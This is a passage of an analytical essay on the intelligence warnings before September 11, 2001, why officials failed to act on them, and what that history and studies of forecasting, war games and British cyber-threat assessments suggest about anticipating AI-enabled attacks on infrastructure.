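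The memo shows that Clarke did ask for the meeting urgently, and he waited more than seven months for it. Rice was right that most of the decisions the memo requested concerned Afghanistan and its neighbors, not airports or visas. When Slade Gorton, a former senator on the commission, asked Clarke whether there was the remotest chance that adopting all his January recommendations immediately would have prevented September 11, Clarke answered "No."

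Clarke and Rice also disagreed about what cabinet members could have achieved that summer. Clarke argued that daily cabinet-level meetings during an earlier alert, in December 1999, had made agency heads search their own files, and that the same pressure in 2001 might have uncovered the names of two hijackers. Rice answered that the agencies were already looking hard and that there had been no "silver bullet." She told the commission she understood that the FBI had ordered its 56 field offices to watch suspected terrorists more closely and contact informants. But the FBI could find no record of receiving such an instruction, apart from an April message that did not mention a threat inside the country. The evidence on that point favors Clarke, although nobody can know what more meetings would have produced.

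Clarke's warning had become more vivid but no more specific by the September 4 meeting. He wrote to Rice that day and asked officials to imagine a future in which hundreds of Americans lay dead in several countries, including the United States. He said this could happen at any time.

### The threat reports of spring and summer 2001

Reports of planned attacks increased in the spring. Many concerned Abu Zubaydah, an organizer of al-Qaeda's failed plots around the millennium. One source said he would attack a country that analysts thought might be Israel, Saudi Arabia or India. In May an informant walked into the FBI and said there was a plan to attack London, Boston and New York, and an anonymous caller told an American embassy that bin Laden's supporters would use "high explosives" in the United States. Nobody could corroborate the caller's claim. According to the 9/11 Commission, on May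 24 alone officials were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada.

By late June, Clarke had counted six reports in which al-Qaeda members spoke of a coming attack. In another, a source said something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later said that "the system was blinking red." Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, asked whether bin Laden might be bluffing to study how the Americans reacted, but Tenet was sure he was not.

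Several reports gave a date or time frame. On June 22 the CIA told its station chiefs about a possible suicide attack within days. Another report predicted a "severe blow" within two weeks. Officials worried particularly about July 4, and Clarke wrote on June 28 that a major attack or series of attacks was likely in July. None of these attacks happened. In mid-July, new reports suggested that bin Laden had delayed his plans, perhaps by as much as two months, and Clarke passed on a similar warning on July 27.

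A delay of two months from the middle of July would have ended in the middle of September, closer to the actual date than any other prediction. But officials could not have known that it was more accurate than the earlier ones. The 9/11 Commission could not say for certain whether that summer's reports concerned the September 11 plot.

Most of the reports pointed to attacks abroad, where specific threats led governments to take precautions. The United States closed its embassy in Yemen and moved ships out of Bahrain. Italy put antiaircraft batteries at Genoa's airport for the July summit that Bush attended. On July 2, the FBI told US police forces that it had no credible information about an attack in the United States but could not rule one out.

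Officials also had information about hijacking. In late May, after a report about a possible hostage plot, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that terrorists might hijack a plane to free prisoners. It also raised the possibility of suicide hijackings in a CD-ROM it gave to airlines and airports, but added that "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction." The CIA's warning about an explosive-packed plane, by then almost three years old, was some indication of what al-Qaeda intended, though a poor one.

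In her testimony, Rice called the summer's reports troubling but said that "they don't tell us when; they don't tell us where ..." She was right about the time, place and method, but "who" was an overstatement. Officials knew that the danger came from bin Laden's network, even if they did not know which men he would send.

### The brief of August 6, 2001

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." It was the 36th item about bin Laden or al-Qaeda in Bush's briefs that year, and the first about the possibility of an attack in the United States. Two analysts involved told the commission they had seen it as a chance to explain that the danger was current and serious.

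Much of the article described past events, including bin Laden's statements of 1997 and 1998, the embassy bombings, and a failed plot against Los Angeles airport in 1999. It mentioned the 1998 report of a hijacking to free Abdel Rahman but said that the report could not be corroborated. On the current threat, it said that the FBI had seen activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks," including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. It added that the FBI was running about 70 investigations that the bureau considered related to bin Laden and was looking into the May call about explosives.

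Rice told the commission that the brief was "historical information based on old reporting." Two days after she testified, the White House released the text and a fact sheet, reprinted in *White House Releases Text of Declassified Intelligence Briefing* (2004). An official told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the brief "contains no warning of the attacks of Sept. 11," and that agencies were already pursuing the two new concerns it raised. The National Security Archive (2004) contrasted the text with what officials had said about it for two years.

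The official was right that nobody could have found the September 11 plot in the article. But "historical" describes it poorly, because it covered investigations that were still open. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he would have acted if his advisers had told him there was a cell in the United States. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack there again before September 11.

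The analysts repeated a 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to retaliate in Washington but left out a report from the same year about flying a plane into a city, an omission that the 2026 release makes easier to see. They told Bush about a hijacking to take hostages, without mentioning that an aircraft could be used as a weapon.

Bush learned little more in the following weeks. In an August 28 item quoted by Israel National News, analysts called bin Laden's operations "expert and flexible" and said he could threaten the United States even when security was tight. Late in the month, a foreign intelligence service reported that Abu Zubaydah was considering attacks in the United States, but it gave no target, date or method. Michael Morell of the CIA briefed Bush in Florida at 8 a.m. on September 11. In WABE's *Sept. 11 Revealed The Importance And Limits Of The President's Daily Briefing*, Morell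 rejects the "press reporting and myth" that he delivered a warning that morning.

### Two names

The government's most specific information about the plot concerned two of the hijackers, and it was not in any of these warnings. On August 22, the immigration service told two FBI analysts that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had entered the United States on July 4. It had no record that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had left since arriving in January 2000. The government put both men on a watchlist on August 24. On August 28, one of the analysts asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar. She marked the request "Routine," which gave the office 30 days. Fourteen days later, on September 11, both men helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

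With these names, agents might have caught two of the 19 hijackers. But the analysts were interested in the two men because of their links to a suspect in the Cole bombing, and had no information at the time that the men planned to hijack a plane.

The first premise is therefore true of strategic warning. Officials knew who the enemy was, and several times they read that it wanted to attack inside the United States. They could have acted on this. The FAA, for example, had the authority to order tighter screening without knowing a date, but none of its directives that summer increased security at checkpoints or on aircraft. Easterly's stronger claim, that the pieces together would have compelled a decision, is harder to support because the pieces also pointed to truck bombs, germ weapons and embassies abroad, and no official had the right target or date.

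| Warning | Actor | Country | Method | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily brief, September 10, 1998 | Al-Qaeda | US | Plane packed with explosives | Washington or another city | None |
| Daily brief, December 4, 1998 | Bin Laden and allies | US | Hijacking for hostages, among others | Unnamed US aircraft | Possibly before December 20, 1998 |
| Clarke's memo, January 25, 2001 | Al-Qaeda | Members present in US | None | None | None |
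| Threat reports, spring and summer 2001 | Mostly al-Qaeda | Mostly abroad | Various | Mostly none | Several, nearly all wrong |
| Daily brief, August 6, 2001 | Al-Qaeda | US | Hijacking, explosives or other | Federal buildings in New York, possibly | None |
| Clarke's note, September 4, 2001 | Al-Qaeda | Several, including US | None | None | "At any time" |
| FBI search, late August 2001 | Two named men | US | None | None | None |

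## Why the September 11 warnings did not lead to action

According to the argument's second premise, institutions discount methods of attack that they have not yet faced. Other explanations have been offered for why the government did so little with its strategic warnings. The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of policy, capabilities and management as well as imagination. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence, had studied Pearl Harbor and concluded that officials could not tell true signs from false ones. Sean Lawson thinks officials before September 11 imagined too many new dangers rather than too few.

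### The commission's four failures

The commission used "imagination" largely to mean officials' sense of how big the danger was. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11, according to *Foresight — and Hindsight*. Clinton and Bush both told the commission they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous, but the commission doubted they knew how many people he might kill, or how soon.

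Officials never agreed on how serious a threat al-Qaeda posed. In his September 4 note, Clarke described one school of thought that in effect treated the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. If that was right, existing policy might be enough. Others saw al-Qaeda as the leading edge of a much larger movement. A National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment by the intelligence agencies, might have forced a debate. But the agencies completed none on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks, and the six-page update from 1997 mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda.

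Policy failed because the presidents had too few options. Officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations considered an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable. The commission found no sign that anyone had offered Clinton a smaller step, such as basing special forces in or near the country. The United States warned the Taliban four times that it would hold them responsible for further attacks by bin Laden, but before September 11 neither president retaliated for the bombing of the Cole. The commission thought stronger measures must have seemed out of proportion to the threat.

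The agencies were still relying on capabilities they had built for the Cold War. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed as many as 13 options for military strikes and recommended none of them. The air defense command planned only for hijacked planes coming from overseas. The FBI had no good way to connect what its agents in the field knew. Its acting director learned only on September 11 that the bureau was hunting for two al-Qaeda suspects and had arrested an extremist who was taking flying lessons.

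The main evidence of bad management is the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, which began long before the FBI's search for them in August 2001. In late 1999, analysts at the National Security Agency read communications about two men named Khalid and Nawaf and suspected that they belonged to an "operational cadre." The agency could have found Nawaf's surname in its own database, but it did not think that was its job and waited to be asked. American officials lost track of the two men in Bangkok in January 2000. On January 14, the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking them. The next day, the two men landed in Los Angeles. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI.

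The commission listed ten missed opportunities of this sort. Officials could have taken most of them without imagining an airliner as a weapon, but it is less clear that doing so would have stopped the plot. The commission thought that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist would probably not have been enough, because al-Qaeda adapted when some of its men could not enter the country, and neither was one of the pilots.

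In December 1999 the same agencies had worked together well. Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives over the Canadian border. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, sent out information freely, and some of it reached local police and airport managers. The commission gave part of the credit to worries about Y2K but at least as much to publicity, since Ressam's arrest led the news for a week. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, nearly all the warnings were secret. Al-Qaeda was no more familiar in 1999 than in 2001, so the group's novelty cannot explain the weaker response in 2001. But the 1999 plots were bombings, so the episode doesn't show whether officials could have mobilized against a method they had not seen before.

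### The procedure against surprise

After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies spent decades working out how to avoid another surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The commission found that nearly all their methods had four steps in common:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs, where feasible.
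4. Adopt defenses against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange an earlier alarm.

Analysts need to consider a method of attack before they can identify its signs and ask field offices to report them. An analyst who has never considered an airliner as a weapon has no reason to treat flying lessons as a sign of an attack, and so no reason to ask field offices to report them.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which was responsible for warning of terrorist attacks, never studied from the terrorists' point of view how they might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commission believed that such a study would soon have shown that the plotters' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. The center also did not list the warning signs of such an attack, although suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious one.

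The center did not request intelligence on such signs, and the officials who managed collection did not require it. The FBI came across two signs anyway. In July 2001 it had its report on flight training in Arizona, and in August its agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. CIA officials briefed George Tenet on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but the news had no effect on the government's warnings.

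The intelligence agencies and the aviation security experts both neglected to study defenses against a suicide hijacking. The FAA received many threat reports that mentioned aircraft and responded to the specific, credible ones, but it did not examine how well the whole security system would withstand such an attack. According to *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a serious study could have led it to harden cockpit doors, put air marshals on domestic flights, search passengers flagged by its screening system, and tell crews to expect a different kind of hijacker.

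Several officials had imagined such an attack. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the possibilities. But it wrongly assumed that al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to win the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, and it judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for him.

In 1998, Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. He told the commission that his worry about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to set the rules for using them, and they had no mechanism for getting his decision. The exercise ended without a clear answer. For another exercise, about a war in Korea, military planners considered a scenario in which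 a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject.

The commission wrote that the possibility of aircraft being used as weapons was "imaginable, and imagined," so "failure of imagination" is a loose description of what went wrong. The larger failure was that nobody turned the idea into a list of warning signs, a request for intelligence or a set of defenses. The commission concluded that the methods for avoiding surprise "were not really tried," except in analysts' work on al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

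The commission knew which method al-Qaeda had used and tested the procedure only on that one. Officials in 1999 did not know the method, so the Counterterrorist Center's analytic group of 30 to 40 people would have had to repeat the work for truck bombs, boats, missiles and poisons. If flying lessons had been on a list of warning signs, officials would probably have taken Moussaoui's arrest more seriously, but it is unclear whether they would have found the other plotters in time. The case for stronger cockpit doors depends less on hindsight, because they would have helped against any hijacker who wanted to fly the plane himself.

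### Signals and noise

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) reconstructs what American officials knew before December 7, 1941. They could read top-secret Japanese codes, and most of the time they correctly predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But much of their evidence pointed to an advance southward or into Siberia. Wohlstetter called evidence that points to the enemy's real plan a "signal" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise." *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes her conclusion that the country failed to foresee the attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not a lack of relevant ones. Intelligence officers have called this difficulty "the Roberta Wohlstetter Problem."

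In 2001, the relevant warnings were mixed with a great deal of noise. Clarke testified that warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably the hundreds of thousands. He thought a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among many. Some attacks predicted for that summer did not happen, which probably made other warnings easier to dismiss. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling listed among the ordinary causes of surprise an alarm that goes off so often that someone disconnects it.

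People also forget the noise after an attack. In a 1965 article excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Wohlstetter observed that most accounts of Pearl Harbor left out the confusion and kept the signals, which now looked "stark and preternaturally clear." This is an effect of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that people could have seen it coming. The 9/11 Commission quoted Wohlstetter and asked whether its own insights would have meant anything to people at the time.

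Easterly's list of ignored warnings is open to the same doubt. The flight-school memo, the two names and the classified reports were all real, but she chose them knowing how the plot ended. One way to test such a list is to imagine a different attack and look for equally good warnings of it. If al-Qaeda had set off a radioactive bomb in September 2001, investigators would have found an intelligence article from that February titled "Bin Ladin's Interest in Biological, Radiological Weapons" and asked why nobody had acted on it.

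Noise explains little about Mihdhar and Hazmi, however, because analysts had already picked them out as suspicious.

The amount of noise also depends on what people are listening for. Wohlstetter thought it was especially hard to hear a signal while "listening for the wrong signal." A list of telltale signs, such as the commission wanted, is a way to decide what to listen for, so her account complements the commission's. She did not expect any method to remove the uncertainty, and she advised making plans that work despite it. In 1965 she added that governments should prepare a range of responses suited to ambiguous information, but Clinton and Bush had few such responses to choose from.

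Schelling came closer than Wohlstetter to the argument's second premise. He wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable," and he feared "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely." But he also attributed surprise to unclear responsibilities, secrecy, procrastination, watchmen afraid to wake their superiors, and bad luck.

### Lawson's reply

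Lawson's September 2026 essay reverses the commission's phrase and blames "over active imaginations." He argues that officials in the late 1990s imagined every new technological threat they could and did not know which to concentrate on. He draws partly on his experience as an intern at a California research center in 1999, where he wrote up incidents of chemical and biological terrorism for a database, including most of those involving Aum Shinrikyo. This Japanese cult killed people with sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it failed with anthrax because germ weapons are very hard to make and spread. A decade of warnings about an electronic Pearl Harbor had also come to little. Lawson argues that officials kept worrying about germ weapons and cyberattacks while al-Qaeda prepared a plot that didn't need them.

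Hoffman (2001), in *Re-Thinking Terrorism in Light of a War on Terrorism*, put a similar case to a House subcommittee 15 days after the attacks. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, said that attention had gone to car and truck bombs at one extreme and to germs, chemicals and computers at the other. Hijacking, an old and proven tactic, lay in between. He thought planners had assumed that preparing for the most catastrophic attack would take care of any lesser one. He would have had them think less about the Tokyo subway and more about the Air France plane that Algerian militants hijacked in December 1994, which he said they had meant to crash into Paris. (The commission thought it more likely that they had meant to blow it up over the city.)

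Hoffman's version fits the facts better than Lawson's. Clarke's March 2001 warning shows that officials had not neglected truck bombs, which are about as low-tech as hijackings.

### Time and money before 2001

Federal counterterrorism exercises concentrated on exotic threats. In *Analysis of Federal Counterterrorist Exercises* (1999), the General Accounting Office (GAO) counted 201 exercises between June 1995 and June 1998. In 139 of them, the imaginary terrorists had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although intelligence agencies considered guns and ordinary explosives more likely. The figure of 139 is slightly too high because auditors included exercises with both kinds of weapon. Of the 97 exercises the Defense Department led, 89 involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its officials said that training for the hardest case also prepared people for easier ones, the assumption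 Hoffman later criticized.

Exercises with conventional weapons also increased, from 9 in the first year to 32 in the third, at about the same rate as the others, which grew from 23 to 84. But all 201 exercises were about responding to terrorists, and practicing a response, even to a hijacking, would not have made it harder to carry a knife through a checkpoint.

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, published its last spending figures before the attacks in the summer of 2001. By OMB's count, spending on exotic threats grew fastest, but spending on conventional terrorism did not fall:

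| Purpose | 1998 | 2001 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism with conventional weapons | $5.49 billion | $7.98 billion | 45% |
| Defense against weapons of mass destruction | $0.57 billion | $1.72 billion | 203% |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | $1.18 billion | $2.45 billion | 109% |

Conventional terrorism's share of the total fell from about 76 percent to 66 percent, but it still received about half of the new money. Much of that went to the State Department, whose terrorism budget rose from $196 million to $1.28 billion after al-Qaeda bombed two embassies. OMB said that terrorism programs had trouble competing for money "until an emergency throws them into the spotlight." That supports Easterly's explanation that acting early looks too costly.

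Lawson is right that exotic threats took up a great deal of officials' attention, but he would need more evidence to show that they displaced work on hijacking. The best evidence would be a record of someone turning down work on aircraft to work on biological or computer attacks. Without such a record, one could compare agencies. If exotic threats did displace work on hijacking, agencies that had little to do with those threats should have handled the danger from aircraft better.

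The FAA does not fit that pattern. Its parent, the Transportation Department, spent nothing on defense against weapons of mass destruction in 1998 or 1999 and only $2.5 million in 2001. The department's terrorism budget grew by 68 percent over the same years, though nearly all the growth came in 1999. Its spending on protecting infrastructure also rose, from $21.5 million in 1998 to $79.5 million in 2001, but germ weapons had hardly left the FAA short of money for terrorism. The FAA still did not study how to defend a plane against a suicide hijacker. In the clearest recorded case of displacement, planners dropped the scenario of an airliner hitting the Pentagon so that they could concentrate on Korea, a danger half a century old.

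Lawson's explanation is more plausible for the people with the least time. The Counterterrorist Center's few analysts applied the methods for guarding against surprise to germs and nuclear material but not to aircraft, and Clarke briefed Bush on cybersecurity but not on al-Qaeda. Neither case shows that they would otherwise have spent the time on hijackings. Skepticism about exotic weapons did not keep officials from underestimating the threat either. A few months before September 11, the center's head of analysis until 1999 wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism as a matter of "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism. The commission cited this as an example of how officials had played down the danger.

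### Which explanations fit AI-enabled attacks

The budget figures are hard to reconcile with the second premise as its supporters usually state it. If institutions always discounted unfamiliar methods of attack, the government would not have tripled its spending on defenses against weapons that terrorists had rarely used. Officials prepared for some unfamiliar attacks but neglected one that combined two familiar tactics, hijacking and suicide bombing, so novelty alone does not explain which dangers they took seriously.

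The failures of policy and management apply more readily to AI because they do not depend on the method of attack being new. Evidence of an intrusion may be split among an AI company, a water utility and several agencies, each waiting to be asked for it, as the National Security Agency waited in 1999. Protection also costs money before anyone can point to the damage it would prevent. The commission wrote that a major effort is hardest to mount "while a problem still seems minor." These failures are the strongest basis for comparing AI with September 11. The four-step procedure also applies to AI. Officials have already taken the first step by imagining AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure many times. The remaining question is whether anyone has agreed on the signs of such an attack, is looking for them and has prepared defenses.

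Wohlstetter's account also applies to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where defenders have to find a serious intrusion among an enormous number of trivial ones. If a serious intrusion succeeds, today's warnings will look far clearer than they do now, so their apparent clarity in hindsight will be poor evidence that officials ignored something obvious.

Lawson's explanation counts against the comparison. In 2001 officials discussed, practiced for and paid to prevent a computer attack on the power grid, among other dangers. An AI-enabled attack on the grid is a new form of that danger, so on his account a simpler threat that gets less notice would be a better match for al-Qaeda's plot. The spending figures support his view of what officials were watching, but they do not show that it drew attention away from other threats. Easterly, however, expects attackers to use AI mainly to do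 familiar things on a larger scale. Ordinary break-ins at hundreds of small water utilities in the same week could fall into the gap that Hoffman described, because they would be too ordinary for people preparing for a digital Pearl Harbor and too large for those who deal with everyday computer crime.

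## How well security agencies foresee new methods of attack

Avoiding surprise begins with thinking of the attack in advance. Before September 11, officials thought of some new methods and missed others, so their record does not show whether an agency that tried harder would have done better. Researchers have compared famous failures and scored thousands of analysts' forecasts, but those forecasts were mostly about familiar questions involving governments and armed conflict. Forecasts about AI offer a more direct test. Since January 2024, British officials have been publishing forecasts of how attackers would use it, and enough time has passed to check several.

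### Why failures keep happening

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed the major ones mainly on leaders' psychology. Analysts had often noticed the relevant facts, and leaders had often dismissed correct estimates. He therefore thought nobody could separate an intelligence failure from a policy failure.

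Betts was also skeptical of the usual remedies. Some take more time than leaders have, and others create new problems. Analysts who always describe the worst case will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore their warnings. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate, but colleagues easily dismiss someone whose job is to disagree. Merging agencies brings the evidence together but removes the rival office that might have caught a mistake. E-IR, a website on international relations, compares reform to whack-a-mole, because new weaknesses seem to appear after each one.

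The classic cases in this literature include Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. The victims knew about tanks and aircraft but misjudged whether and when the enemy would use them. Betts's argument is therefore mostly about reading an enemy's intentions, and it does not test whether agencies can foresee a new method. His claim that intelligence failures are inevitable also gives no failure rate, since it would be true of an agency that fails once in 50 years or one that fails every month.

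Famous failures don't show how often agencies foresee new methods of attack, because successes are much harder to see. Cynthia Grabo, a career warning analyst for the US government, wrote in *Warning Intelligence* that "a non-event attracts no attention," and that people can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. A correct warning may even look like a mistake, as when analysts predict an invasion and the attacker calls it off because the victim mobilized.

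In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that officials stopped. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when Navy codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet was going and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to send his carriers. He also compared the 1998 embassy bombings with a 1993 plot to blow up landmarks in New York, which the FBI stopped with the help of an informant inside the group. Dahl concluded that precise tactical warning and leaders' receptiveness to it matter most, and that broad strategic warning did much less to prevent attacks. He thought that officials had lacked specific intelligence before Pearl Harbor, which puts him at odds with Wohlstetter.

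Neither of Dahl's examples of success involved a new method. Carriers had been attacking ships and bases for months before Midway, and the New York plotters wanted to use vehicle bombs four months after one had exploded under the World Trade Center. But his findings suggest that agencies can learn of a new method without having imagined it, because an informant can report a plan that no analyst would have thought of. An AI company could give a similar warning when a customer uses its model to break into a network, if the company is monitoring for such use and someone believes the warning.

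Bruce Hoffman put more weight on receptive leaders. In testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, which the Council on Foreign Relations summarized in June 2026 under the title *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, he argued that even the best intelligence does not help if political leaders will not or cannot act. He cited Israel before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the President's Daily Brief of August 6, 2001, which he called the 36th such warning that year. But the earlier items were not about an attack inside the United States, and even the August 6 brief did not meet Dahl's other condition, that the warning be specific.

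### Scoring analysts' forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their own predictions. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) did so for the Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the unit's 15 analysts attached a numerical probability to most of their forecasts, although they left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the unit then checked the forecasts against what had happened.

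The researchers started with 3,881 judgments. They excluded explanations of past events, forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely," forecasts without a numerical probability, and forecasts whose outcome was unclear. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained. In 94 percent of them, the analysts had either given a probability above 50 percent to something that happened or a probability below 50 percent to something that did not.

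That figure treats a cautious forecast and a confident one alike, so Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score. For each forecast, they took the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squared it:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

An analyst who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The Canadian average was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the predicted events that happened, would have scored 0.240.

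The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious, especially on difficult or important questions. Their forecasts became more accurate when the researchers moved the probabilities closer to certainty, for example by treating a 75 percent chance as 90 percent. Officials are more often described as overconfident.

The study did not test whether analysts could foresee new methods of attack. One sample forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Another was about whether distrust would keep a country and a certain group from forming a stronger alliance. Analysts can answer questions like these from the past behavior of people they already follow. The score also covers only the questions they thought to ask. The Arab uprisings began in the unit's region during the study, but an analyst who had never considered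 the possibility would have lost no points for missing them.

Mandel and Barnes had excluded the roughly 20 percent of numerical forecasts with unclear outcomes, usually ones where the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. When they included those forecasts with partial credit, the average score rose only to 0.090. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 that used words such as "likely." Accuracy was again very good, and they found no evidence that this was because the topics were easy. However, the topics may still have been familiar to the analysts.

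From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored tournaments in which university groups competed to predict world events. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so their success was not just luck. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Training in probability and working in a team that shared information also helped. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* puts the advantage of teams at roughly 10 percent.

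The tournaments did not test whether people could foresee new methods of attack either. Participants received a list of questions and could revise their answers until each question closed, so they did not have to notice a danger that nobody had asked about. Still, the results are useful once someone has posed the question. A trained team could probably give a decent estimate of whether a computer attack will cut off power to an American city for more than a day by the end of 2027. The estimate could be less accurate than usual, because forecasters normally begin with how often similar events have happened, and a new method has little or no history.

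### What exercises can show

Agencies also try to anticipate new methods by acting them out. A red team attacks its own side's systems, or makes plans as an enemy would. In a war game, players make decisions in an imagined conflict and umpires decide what follows. In a "day after" exercise, players face an imagined catastrophe, then return to the present to discuss what would have helped.

Red teams produce the firmest evidence because they can test real equipment. Eligible Receiver, the Pentagon's 1997 test of its own networks, showed that defenders could miss an intrusion for days. The British government has recently tried frontier AI systems as a sort of red team on its own networks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds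 of potential security problems, some critical. A red team can show that a weakness exists and that someone with its skills could find it, but not that an enemy wants to use it.

War games are better at revealing problems with decisions than at estimating damage. In Clarke's 1998 exercise with the hijacked Learjet, Pentagon officials discovered that they had no mechanism for getting the president's orders in time, which was worth knowing whether or not terrorists ever used a Learjet. But a game provides almost no evidence about how much damage an attack would do, because the designers and umpires decide details such as how long a simulated blackout lasts.

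War games can also give planners ideas they lacked. Thomas Schelling, who helped run games for the US government in the 1960s, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opposing team may think of some of them, but is less likely to if its members have the same training and read the same reports as the planners.

"Day after" exercises took their name from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. RAND turned the idea into a method in the early 1990s and soon applied it to computer attacks. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes a 1996 RAND study in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbors and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson says cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. The study's designers picked a plausible enemy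 and region but, judging by the war so far, greatly overestimated the effect of cyberattacks.

Lawson mainly objects to how people use such scenarios afterward. His essay responded to an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for a major cyberattack. He argues that journalists treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, and the worry of serious people as a reason to worry. The exercise cannot show that the threat is real, because its designers wrote the catastrophe into it. He also thinks that companies aim these stories at Congress to get policies that benefit them.

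The planners reply that they are preparing for an attack rather than forecasting one. They want to learn beforehand who would call whom, which supplies would run out and which laws would hinder the response. The 1996 study, for instance, was about which security research the Pentagon should pay for. Lawson accepts much of this. He quotes Dwight Eisenhower as saying that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and acknowledges that political scientists have been making war games more systematic.

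The reply works as long as planners stick to it. An official who runs an exercise to find gaps in a response, then tells Congress that it "revealed" the danger of the imagined attack, is treating a planning tool as a prediction. Lawson makes the opposite mistake by classing Eligible Receiver as fiction alongside the television film *American Blackout*. Both told a story, but in Eligible Receiver the attackers got into real military computers. Readers can judge a finding by whether it would still be true if the scenario never happened. The undetected intrusion and the missing link to the president would pass this test, but the three-week blackout would not.

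### British forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published the clearest official forecasts of what AI would do for attackers. Its analysts use a standard scale that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities ("unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent), so outsiders can score the forecasts roughly as Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian ones. The forecasts also come close to what ministers read in private. Tech Monitor reported that when the government published the second forecast in May 2025, the minister Pat McFadden said he was declassifying an intelligence assessment.

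The first, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), looked two years ahead. It predicted that AI would improve existing methods and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It estimated that AI would help novice criminals most in writing convincing emails to trick people into giving up passwords. AI would not help them move from one computer to another inside a network, and it would help even the most capable states only a little with this.

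The analysts based the whole forecast on the stated assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes society as a whole. They advised readers to keep this assumption under review. This was a reasonable way to write a forecast, but it excluded the possibility of such a breakthrough, for which a forecast would have been most useful.

The NCSC dropped the assumption in the second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, and wrote instead that "technical surprise is likely." The table compares four of its judgments from May 2025 and one from November 2026 with what had happened by early December 2026.

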